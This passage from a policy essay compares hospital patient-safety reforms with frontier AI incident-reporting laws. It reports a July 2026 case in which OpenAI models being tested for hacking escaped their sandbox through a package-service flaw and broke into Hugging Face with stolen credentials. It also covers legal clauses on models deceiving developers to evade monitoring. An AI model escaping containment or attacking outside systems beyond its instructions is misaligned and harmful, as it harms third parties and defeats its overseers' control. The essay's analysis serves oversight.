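Francis later led a second review, *The Freedom to Speak Up* (2015), which found that the health service did not always support staff who raised concerns. According to the National Guardian's Office, the review led to the creation of the office and a network of Freedom to Speak Up guardians. Staff can approach a guardian in their organisation if they don't trust their own manager, or if telling the manager achieved nothing. The guardian passes on the concern and tries to make sure that the person who raised it does not suffer as a result. The national office trained and supported the guardians and reviewed how particular organisations had treated people who spoke up.

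The network grew to more than 1,500 guardians, according to the office's last annual report, *Every Voice Counts* (2026). Guardians handled about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and more than 32,000 in 2023–24. As with incident reports, a rising count is hard to interpret. Most cases concerned how colleagues treated each other, and only about a fifth involved patient safety or the quality of care.

Other measures suggest that less was achieved. In the health service's national staff survey, about six in ten staff said in 2021 that they felt safe raising concerns, and the share had hardly changed by 2024. Only about half expected their employer to do anything. In an independent study published in 2022, Aled Jones and colleagues found that the time and support guardians got from their employers varied widely. Gowpen's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026), based on a survey of guardians, reports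 that many felt privileged to do the work but needed more emotional support.

None of this shows whether patients are safer. The health service's standard contract requires hospitals to have a guardian, so researchers have no ordinary hospitals without one for comparison. Introducing guardians in stages could have provided a temporary comparison group.

The Dash review of July 2025 also recommended closing the National Guardian's Office. Patient Safety Learning quotes the review's reasoning that guardians "have been established across providers", so the office's work could move elsewhere. The government later abandoned the review's plan for HSSIB but went ahead with closing the office. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) set the closure for the end of June 2026.

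The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard* (2025) confirmed that hospitals would have to keep their guardians in 2026–27. Since 1 July, NHS England has supported the guardians' networks and provided their basic training online. Oversight has passed to the Care Quality Commission, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026). Employers have taken on more of the remaining support. The law firm Mills & Reeve advises them that they must ensure guardians complete their training and have psychological support. Meanwhile, a national assistance programme for employees is due to close on 31 December.

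According to Patient Safety Learning, the *Health Service Journal* reported in April 2026 that experts had warned the change would have a "chilling effect" on staff. NHS England also holds hospitals to their budgets and waiting times, so a nurse in Donnelly's position might doubt that it is the right body to protect her. But it has more power over a hospital's managers than the small national office had. It is too early to know which matters more.

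Problems with speaking up existed long before the office closed and have continued since. McCarthy (2026), in *Staff tell Putney hospital bosses that speaking up brings repercussions*, reports that in October staff of the group that runs St George's and Queen Mary's hospitals in London told its board in public that colleagues had faced repercussions for raising concerns.

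## How much harm fell in hospitals, and what separated success from failure

A hospital could have fewer line infections and drug errors and still injure as many patients as before, if other kinds of harm grew. To tell whether hospitals became safer overall, researchers have to count every kind of harm. They usually do this by reading patients' records, because staff report little of the harm that occurs. Results from studies of American hospitals since 2002 range from no detectable change in overall harm to a fall of more than a third.

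### Counts of total harm

Hospitals seem to have made little progress in the years just after *To Err Is Human*. *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010) covers ten North Carolina hospitals from 2002 to 2007. Nurses searched the records for "triggers", clues that care might have harmed the patient, and doctors then decided whether it had. They found 588 harms in 2,341 admissions, or about 25 per 100. The rate per day in hospital fell by 1% a year, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). The nurses read the records in random order, so if they became stricter as they went along, this would have affected every year alike.

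The study was too small to rule out real progress. Its confidence interval ran from a fall of 6% a year to a rise of 4%, or from 27% less harm to 22% more over five years. A second team of nurses, from outside the hospitals, found that preventable harm fell by 8% a year, or about a third over five years, with borderline significance (p = 0.06), while the hospitals' own nurses found no significant change.

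Healthcare Dive reports better news from a much larger study, which covered 244,542 adults in 3,156 hospitals between 2010 and 2019. The study used a federal monitoring system that checks records for 21 harms, including drug reactions, infections, pressure ulcers and falls.

| Patients | Harms per 1,000 stays in 2010 | In 2019 | Change | Yearly change after adjustment for patients and hospitals |
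|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 218 | 139 | down 36% | down 6% |
| Heart failure | 168 | 116 | down 31% | down 5% |
| Pneumonia | 195 | 119 | down 39% | down 6% |
| Major surgery | 204 | 130 | down 36% | down 7% |
| All other conditions (from 2012) | 70 | 70 | none | down 3% |

The last row presumably represents most hospital patients, although it supplied only 22% of the sample. Its raw rate did not change, but its adjusted rate fell because the later patients appeared to be at higher risk. If they were in fact sicker, hospitals had improved. But hospitals may only have become more thorough at recording illnesses, in which case the adjustment exaggerates the improvement. The researchers left open how far any of these trends reflected safer care.

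The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, estimated how common harm was before tracing what hospitals did about it. Its *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2010) gave the first national estimate, that 27% of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 had suffered some harm. Its *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) put the figure at 25% for October 2018.

That difference could be due to chance. The samples had only 780 and 770 patients, so the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of six points to a rise of two. Changes between the studies may also have hidden some improvement. Of 21 chronic conditions that Medicare tracks, 15 had become more common, and the recorded rate of chronic kidney disease had risen from 12.3% to 24.5%. The later reviewers also counted more harms from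 leaving out necessary care.

In Massachusetts, the insurers of Harvard's hospitals helped to pay for a new review of records, also from 2018. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) reports at least one adverse event in 23.6% of 2,809 admissions to 11 hospitals. Doctors found a preventable event in 6.8% of admissions, and one that was both preventable and serious in 1.0%. Seven patients died from adverse events, and the reviewers thought better care could have prevented one of those deaths.

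### Why the counts do not form a trend line

The Harvard Medical Practice Study found adverse events in 3.7% of admissions in the 1980s. The later Massachusetts rate of 23.6% is about six times as high, but Bates, Lee and Mossburg (2025), in *Are We Safer Today?*, reject the comparison because the methods differ so much. The earlier reviewers had paper charts, which probably had more gaps, and they did not use the modern trigger method. The newer definition is also broad. According to NEJM Journal Watch, an unintended injury counted even if it required only extra monitoring.

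North Carolina's rate of 25 harms per 100 admissions is not directly comparable to the national figure of 25%, though the two look alike. Some North Carolina patients suffered several harms, so only 18% of admissions involved any. The North Carolina reviewers also counted harm that patients already had when they arrived, which HHS OIG excluded.

Judgements about what was preventable vary even more. The national and Massachusetts reviews both covered 2018 and found similar amounts of harm, but doctors judged 43% of it preventable in the national review and 23% in Massachusetts. By their judgement, preventable harm affected 13% of patients in the national review and 7% in Massachusetts. The national review covered Medicare patients, who are older, which may explain part of the gap, but HHS OIG accepts that such judgements are subjective. According to *Variation in detected adverse events using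 trigger tools*, published estimates of the preventable share range from 6% to 83%.

Death certificates suggest that hospitals became more dangerous, but they are an unreliable measure of the trend. *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients* (Oura and Sajantila, 2022) found that deaths attributed to adverse events rose by nearly 16% a year from 2014 to 2019. But certificates name an adverse event as the underlying cause in only 0.24% of deaths. Even if that share applied to all of the roughly 2.5 million Americans who die each year, that would be 6,000 deaths. HHS OIG estimated that adverse events contributed to 15,000 deaths among Medicare patients in October 2008 alone. Contributing to a death is a looser test than being its underlying cause, but certificates clearly leave out many deaths involving adverse events, so a modest change in what doctors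 write on them could produce a large rise.

The large federal study and the two national estimates are easier to reconcile. Suppose the harms on the federal list made up a third of all harm (an invented figure) and fell by 36% while other harms stayed the same. Total harm would fall by 12%, taking the share of patients harmed from 27% to about 24%. That change would be too small to detect in samples of fewer than 800 patients.

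Hospitals therefore very probably reduced several of the kinds of harm they had targeted. Harm overall remained common, affecting around one patient in four on a broad definition, and it is very unlikely to have halved. A National Academy of Medicine commentary of July 2026 calls the overall rate "resistant to change", but its only source for this is the 2022 estimate, which came with a warning about comparing it with the earlier one. The HHS Office of Inspector General's overview page, *Adverse Events*, rules out a direct comparison of the office's two estimates. The commentary's other complaint, that progress is patchy and hard to spread, is better supported.

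These totals cannot show which remedies reduced harm. *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety* explains that long-term studies cannot easily separate the effects of particular programmes, partly because hospitals seldom keep detailed data on when they adopted a new practice. Finding out which remedies worked requires comparing the programmes themselves.

### The six cases side by side

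The table compares the six medical cases on five conditions that might explain why some remedies succeeded. Drug errors have two rows because removing potassium went so differently from computerising prescriptions. The entries are judgements, and a reasonable reader could disagree with several of them.

| Case | Remedy known to work? | Built into equipment? | Outcome frequent and measurable? | Did staff own it? | Could anyone compel change? | Result |
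|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | Plausible, but unproved in trials | Partly | No, deaths are rare | Yes | Yes, insurers and the profession | Fewer deaths; the reforms' share unknown |
| Drug errors: potassium | Yes | Yes, by removing the drug | Deaths no, ampoules yes | Pharmacists did | Yes | Nearly all English wards cleared |
| Drug errors: prescribing software | Against errors, not clearly against injuries | Partly | Errors yes | Often not | Partly, through payments | Fewer errors; no clear fall in injuries |
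| Surgical checklist | Some items yes, the whole list doubtful | No | Complications yes | It varied | The form yes, the conversation no | Large fall in eight hospitals; no clear fall in Ontario |
| Central lines | Yes | Partly | Yes | Often in Michigan, seldom in England | Yes in England and Israel | Large falls; England's programme added nothing detectable |
| Incident reporting | Only if it leads to another fix | No | No, report counts mislead | Few did | Weakly | Hospitals missed half of the harm and changed little |
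| Team training and culture | Training partly, culture programmes no | No | Behaviour yes, attitudes poorly | It varied | Behaviour partly, attitudes no | Better handovers; mixed results for patients |

Efforts to prevent central line infections had the most advantages. Bates and colleagues report that these infections fell by more than 80% in the United States. They credit a reliable way to count infections, research into the causes, and money from government and charities to spread the precautions. Their account draws on one that Pronovost helped to write, and it covers only a success. England's programme also had the science, the funding and a national count, yet its units improved no faster than those waiting to join. These advantages may well explain why infections fell in both countries, but they do not guarantee that a new programme will make infections fall faster.

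### Cases that do not fit

Anaesthetists made monitors compulsory without a trial showing that they saved lives, so reform can't require that kind of proof. But they could see on a capnograph when a breathing tube was misplaced. A surgical team can't see in the same way whether its conversation before an operation has prevented harm, so it depends much more on outcome studies. Knowing what to do is also not enough, since English hospitals took almost 24 years to adopt the safer spinal needle.

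The same case suggests that a remedy doesn't have to be part of the equipment. Rules seem to have protected patients from vincristine accidents while hospitals waited for the needle. By contrast, the Pittsburgh children's hospital built its remedy into software, and more children died afterwards. Equipment helps when it removes a task or a hazard, but it can make care worse if it adds work for busy staff.

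Rare outcomes are a smaller obstacle to measuring safety than they seem, because auditors can sometimes measure something else instead. Deaths from potassium were too rare for any one hospital to track, but auditors could count potassium ampoules. Ticked boxes on a checklist are a much worse substitute, as the video recordings showed.

Removing potassium didn't need much support from doctors, either, and it protected patients whose doctors had never heard of the alert. The anaesthetists in the Danish trial liked their oximeters, but the trial found no fall in complications. Staff support matters most when the remedy is a change in what staff do. In the one English intensive care unit that Matching Michigan transformed, the change depended on senior doctors who would let nurses interrupt them.

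Ontario's government got hospitals to report that they used a checklist in nearly every operation, but no clear benefit followed. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) observed 294 operations in Britain, where the checklist was also compulsory. It found that teams complied meaningfully much less often than hospital records indicated, and that they generally did the sign-out, the checklist's final stage, badly. Michigan, by contrast, relied mainly on persuasion.

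Compulsory measures also cover only the harms that regulators define. Medicare cuts payments to hospitals with high rates of certain injuries and infections, but HHS OIG found that only 5% of the harms in its 2018 sample were on the list for Medicare's main penalty scheme.

In the table, orders worked best when inspectors could check the protection itself, as they could for potassium and, with more effort, for infections in Israel. Where inspectors could check only a form, the remedy worked only if staff believed in it. This pattern is tentative because five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations and the table has only seven rows, several with mixed answers. The cases are also well known and may differ from the many programmes that nobody evaluated.

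### A simple model of harm

A formula helps distinguish a weak remedy from a neglected one. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to hospital data.

$$\text{harm} = \text{exposure} \times \text{risk per exposure} \times (1 - \text{efficacy} \times \text{actual use})$$

Exposure is the number of times patients face a hazard, such as the number of operations. Risk per exposure is the chance of harm each time if staff don't use the remedy. Efficacy is the fraction of that risk the remedy removes when staff use it fully. Actual use ranges from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use).

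The Belgian surgical staff whom Rennie and colleagues studied reported completing 95.5% of the items in the time out, but video recordings showed them completing 46.8%. If a hypothetical remedy cut harm by 40% when staff completed every item, it would cut harm by 38% (0.40 × 0.955) at the reported rate but only 19% at the recorded rate. If the remedy did not work, harm would stay the same whether staff completed half of the items or all of them. The 40% is invented, so these figures are not estimates of what the surgical checklist achieves.

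Outcome data alone can't separate how well a remedy works from how often staff use it. A 19% fall in harm could come from a good remedy that staff use half the time, or from one half as good that they use every time. In the first case the hospital should work on its staff's habits, and in the second it should look for a better remedy. This is why the lack of reliable data on checklist use in Ontario's operating rooms matters so much. For infections and drug errors, Bates and Singh judged that effective remedies exist but that hospitals find them difficult to put into practice, which suggests working on getting them used.

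The case for improving a remedy, rather than extending its use, also grows stronger as use rises. At 46.8% use, raising the remedy's efficacy from 40% to 50% would prevent another 4.7% of the original harm, and raising use by ten percentage points would prevent another 4%. At 95.5% use, the same gain in efficacy would prevent another 9.6%, while raising use to 100% would prevent less than 2%. English intensive care units may have been near this higher level of use when Matching Michigan began, because most already followed the precautions for central lines.

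All of this assumes the benefit is proportional to use, so a team that completes half the items gets half the benefit. That could easily be wrong, because a team might skip only trivial items and lose very little, or skip the one that mattered. Use also depends on how many people take part. In the Danish recordings that Møller and colleagues analysed, the share of people in the room who paused for the checklist averaged 76% and ranged from 45% to 94%. A nurse who keeps laying out instruments may hear the items without taking part in the conversation.

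The model also overestimates the harm prevented if staff skip the remedy when patients need it most. Suppose they use it in 90% of operations, but the other 10% are emergencies that account for 40% of the harm. The remedy then acts on only 60% of the harm, so at 40% efficacy it prevents 24% of the total, not the 36% the formula gives.

### Stopping a service that is not safe

If a remedy doesn't exist, or the staff can't carry it out, the last bracket of the formula stays at one. An institution can still lower harm by cutting exposure. England did this by taking potassium off the wards. It also did this, far too late, by withdrawing an entire service at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where surgeons operated on babies born with heart defects.

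Stephen Bolsin joined the hospital as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988. He soon became worried, he told the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry, that operations took longer and children spent longer on the heart-lung machine than he had seen at the Brompton Hospital in London. The hospital's own figures showed little sign of a problem at that stage. In 1987, 26.5% of children under one died within 30 days of open-heart surgery, not far above the British rate of 21.8%.

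Later results were much harder to explain away. From April 1991 to March 1995, the death rate for open-heart surgery in children under one was about twice as high at Bristol as at other English centres. The worst figures were for the switch operation, in which a surgeon reconnects the heart's two main arteries, which have grown in each other's place. About 61% of newborns who had it at Bristol died, compared with about 10% nationally. In 1995, after a damning report by outside investigators, the Department of Health told the hospital to suspend heart operations on newborns.

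The suspension at Bristol could protect babies without a new technique because surgeons elsewhere were already doing the same operation much more safely. If ten babies who needed the switch operation went to a hospital with the national death rate, one would die on average, compared with six at Bristol. That assumes they were no sicker than other hospitals' patients, could survive the journey, and would find room when they arrived. The babies still needed surgery, so if every hospital had been as dangerous as Bristol, the government would have had to weigh deaths from the operation against deaths from leaving the defect alone.

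Bristol also recruited a new surgeon, Ash Pawade, from Melbourne. Its death rate for open-heart surgery in children under one then fell below the national average. Deaths fell across the country too, so Bristol would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

The public inquiry, chaired by Ian Kennedy, sat from October 1998 to July 2001 and examined the service from 1984 to 1995, according to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *BRI Inquiry Final Report*. It concluded that 30 to 35 more children under one died at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical centre, or about eight a year. That period began more than two years after Bolsin first became concerned.

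## Incident reporting for frontier AI

Officials could look up how many babies had died at Bristol, but frontier AI has no comparable record of what has gone wrong. Governments have begun to require incident reports from developers, partly to create one. The idea comes partly from medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI, and three months later California enacted a law that built on its advice.

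### The reporting duties

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires actual harm. An incident counts if someone dies or is injured because somebody stole or tampered with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or because the developer lost control of a model. It also counts if a model contributes to a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack.

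The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026) and imposes fines (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The EU AI Act instead defines a "serious incident", and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the American term.

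| | California | New York | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations | The same | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What counts | Death, injury or catastrophe; some deception | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
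| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | National regulators |
| Powers | Attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Regulators can investigate and order a system off the market |

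The European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out detailed reporting rules. Developers who sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the European AI Office. Under the EU AI Act, that office can demand information, evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

California's act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports developers send, but doesn't authorise it to investigate an incident or order a fix. The act's fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers must report incidents but face no stated penalty if they don't.

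Illinois has passed a law with the same definition, and it takes effect in 2027. No federal law imposes an equivalent duty. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* mentions a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require developers of leading models to disclose risks. Such a law could also displace California's, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

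These laws have not yet produced a public count of incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially. Both California and New York exempt the reports from public records law. From January 2027, California must send its legislature and governor an anonymized summary each year. A November press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), comes closest to giving a number. It mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their testing environments, but does not list them.

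### A breach in July 2026

The best-documented of these escapes ended inside Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages.

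The models found an unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models compromised those systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before anybody had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI didn't spot suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier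 missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

The reporting went better. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* criticized OpenAI for not saying when it learned of the breach or whether it had attacked anyone else. The technical report, published in August, answered both questions and disclosed an attack on one other outside service, but it was still based on OpenAI's investigation of itself.

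Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. The public part of the process seems to end there, because none of the three state laws assigns an outsider to check that such controls work. California requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess their safeguards, but lets them choose the third parties and the questions.

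### Why the law did not require a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written by two lawyers soon after the breach, concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it in California, New York or Illinois, even if all three states' laws had been in force. The breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply.

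The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had hidden anything from the company. The clause's exception for tests probably didn't apply, since OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real business. KQED took the exception to cover the whole evaluation, which seems too broad a reading. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially increased risk of catastrophe. California's officials evidently agreed that the clause was not satisfied, since *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach fell short of the reporting threshold.

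Arnold and Llerena object that the law puts investigation and reporting in the wrong order. Before it has to report, a developer must decide whether its model used deception and whether a catastrophe has become more likely. Deciding this usually takes an investigation, which a report should prompt. Hospital staff made a similar judgement when they did not report harm that they took to be a side effect of treatment.

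The length of the deadline made no difference in this case. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, so California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, within even New York's 72 hours. But California counts from when a developer discovers an incident, so a shorter deadline would not have helped during the week in which OpenAI didn't know about this one.

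Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that show a safeguard has failed. The July breach meets all three criteria. Arnold and Llerena accept that this would mean more reports. To limit the burden, they suggest letting developers send a brief notice first and the details after the emergency, with less urgent events left for periodic reports. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because a California report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use of the model. Such a report would have revealed little about how hard the sandbox was to escape or why OpenAI took so long to notice.

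### Inconsistent definitions and weak monitoring

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the rules and databases that governments and independent groups use for AI incidents, and found that they differ even on whether an event must cause harm. Totals from these sources therefore measure different things. The public AI Incident Database includes "near harm". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm, and the EU requires the harm to be serious in most cases. The Hugging Face breach would clearly belong in the AI Incident Database and probably in the OECD's count, since damage to property is enough. It would be a doubtful case under the EU's Article 73, and California has ruled it out.

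There is also no agreed way to count repeats. If one fault in a model harms a thousand users, that could count as one incident or a thousand. Hospitals rarely face this problem at that scale, because a nurse's mistake usually affects one patient.

Sidhu and colleagues see the lack of standard rules for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap. Developers have no common method for sorting alerts by severity and no widely adopted system for recording near misses. The evidence may also be split between companies, as it was in July, when the victim knew about the attack but the developer did not. The paper cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Many faults in a cloud service are harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how much dangerous behaviour monitors miss, but it does suggest that developers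 shouldn't depend on automated alerts alone.

More sensitive monitors would catch more incidents but also raise more false alarms for staff to check, as happens in intensive care. The paper reviews frameworks and doesn't estimate how many AI incidents go undetected. Nobody has published an AI equivalent of the American hospital reviews, which compared reports with an independent count of harm.

### Seven choices in designing a system

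*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and health care. It breaks the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to California's law.

| Dimension | Options | California |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly learning |
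| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, staff, users, victims, outsiders, governments | Developers must report to the state; the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and theft of weights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for frontier developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
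| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Review, limited sharing and a yearly summary |

Here a hazard is a flaw in the system, and a situation arises when that flaw comes into contact with the outside world. A flaw in OpenAI's package service was a hazard before any model used it. California's law would not have required a report at that stage, and it did not require one after the attack.

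Wei and Heim's most useful finding, in the first row, is that systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more readily if the report can't get them fined, but an agency that wants to punish a company needs that kind of evidence. England faced the same conflict when it considered moving its hospital investigators into the regulator. California has partly avoided it by fining developers for failing to report, not for having an incident. However, it also fines them for breaking their own safety policies, which an honest report might reveal. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, describes its purpose as producing evidence for future policy.

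The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is seeking to hold Anthropic and OpenAI accountable. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had demanded documents from both, reportedly including material on safety incidents. Later that month, according to Axios, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it needs no new reporting law, and it can get details that a short report to California would leave out. But staff may write fewer notes if they expect an enforcement agency to obtain them. It is not known whether this has happened at either company.

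Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems, each with one goal. In a related proposal, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase would combine mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports and citizen reports. Citizen reports could come from people who experienced an incident or from researchers, journalists and watchdogs. They would have government, industry and non-profit groups all use one reporting standard. In 2025 they argued for requiring reports of all incidents, including near misses. That could reveal harms that look trivial one at a time but add up, though it might also overwhelm the receiving agency with routine reports, as Macrae says happened in health care.

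Overlapping reporting channels can work well, as they do for bird strikes. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation authority's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports arrive through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. By comparison, staff reports in American hospitals captured 14% of harm. But bird strikes are easier to report than many other incidents, because they are easy to recognise and nobody has much reason to hide them. An AI developer may find incidents harder to recognise and have more reason to hide them. Public databases already collect AI incidents, but they can't make up for missing developer reports, because they have little support from industry and often lack the information needed to learn from a case.

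### Hospital mistakes, and advantages hospitals never had

California and New York have avoided the mistake hospital reporting systems made of asking for everything, so their offices are unlikely to be overwhelmed by reports of the AI equivalent of patient falls. But they may have defined incidents so narrowly that an agency would learn of most qualifying events from the news.

In other respects they have repeated what hospitals did. The organisation that had the incident decides whether it counts, and nobody compares its reports with an independent record. The receiving office has little capacity to investigate. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time appointment in September, three months before its duties begin (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Staff who disagree with their employer's decision not to report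 have some legal protection as whistleblowers, but relying on them is a poor substitute for having an inspector who can read the logs.

The lessons from an incident may also not reach other developers. When the English agency learned that hydrogen peroxide in water pipes could poison dialysis patients, it warned every hospital. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the act makes no provision for warning other developers. If another company's sandbox uses a similar package service, its engineers would have to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

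The United States and China also announced a channel for exchanging warnings about AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The channel could matter a great deal if a model in one country attacked systems in the other and the victims mistook this for an attack by a government. But governments can share only what they know, and the US government might not have known about the July breach if OpenAI had not volunteered the information.

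AI regulators do have the advantage of fewer organizations to oversee. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, rates nine leading AI companies, whereas the United States has more than 3,000 hospitals. A small team of inspectors could get to know every frontier developer well.

Stored logs are another advantage. A hospital investigator often has to reconstruct an event from brief notes and fading memories, but a developer can keep a record of each command a model ran. Outside reviewers could search those logs for incidents that the developer had missed or left out. A random sample of 770 records was enough for HHS OIG's reviewers because about a quarter of the patients in it had suffered harm, but a random sample of logs could easily miss rarer incidents. If one test run in 10,000 involved a serious escape, a sample of 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of including one ($1 -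 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$). Reviewers would therefore need software to search all the logs, and they would miss any incidents the software missed. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current records of systems with many agents may be too poor for an investigation, and that keeping users' data threatens privacy.

Once a developer has a fix, it can replace the model behind its service for every user at once. This is more like the airlines' fix for an engine screw than like changing the habits of thousands of nurses. But the developer can't do this for models that people have downloaded, and an update that makes things worse reaches everybody just as fast. Replacing the model behind a service would also have done little for Hugging Face in July, because the attackers included a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and part of the fault lay in how OpenAI ran its tests.

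Having few developers, good logs and quick updates helps only if somebody has the authority to use these advantages, and several proposals would grant that authority. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), signed in September, the governor asked for advice on extending the definition of a reportable incident to cover a range of loss-of-control events. The resulting recommendations, published in November, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California had already passed a law to certify independent organisations that can assess AI models, and the order gives officials until May 2027 to set the criteria for them. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a second New York bill that would require independent audits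 and give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop their models.

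## AI developers' safety policies and the treatment of dissent

Until legislators pass such bills, AI developers largely decide for themselves how to test a model and what to do about the results. Several publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California requires large developers to publish and follow one, but lets them decide most of its contents. Like the WHO's surgical checklist, a framework lists checks to make before a risky step, but each AI company writes its own, judges its own answers and can change the framework at any time.

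### How one framework works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its safety framework in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions up to May 2026, when version 3.3 took effect. The company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. One concerns the production of new chemical or biological weapons. A model would cross another if it sped up AI research enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

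Staff then test models against the thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also writes Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models. The policy has rules on what the company may redact before publication and how it chooses outside reviewers. Since April 2026, those reviewers have needed approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board. The trust can also request a review itself.

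A worrying result should lead to stronger safeguards, many of them technical. In 2024 Anthropic described four layers of safeguards it planned for models able to help with weapons. It would restrict who could use the model for sensitive work, screen questions and answers in real time, search past conversations for misuse, and quickly close any new way around the safeguards.

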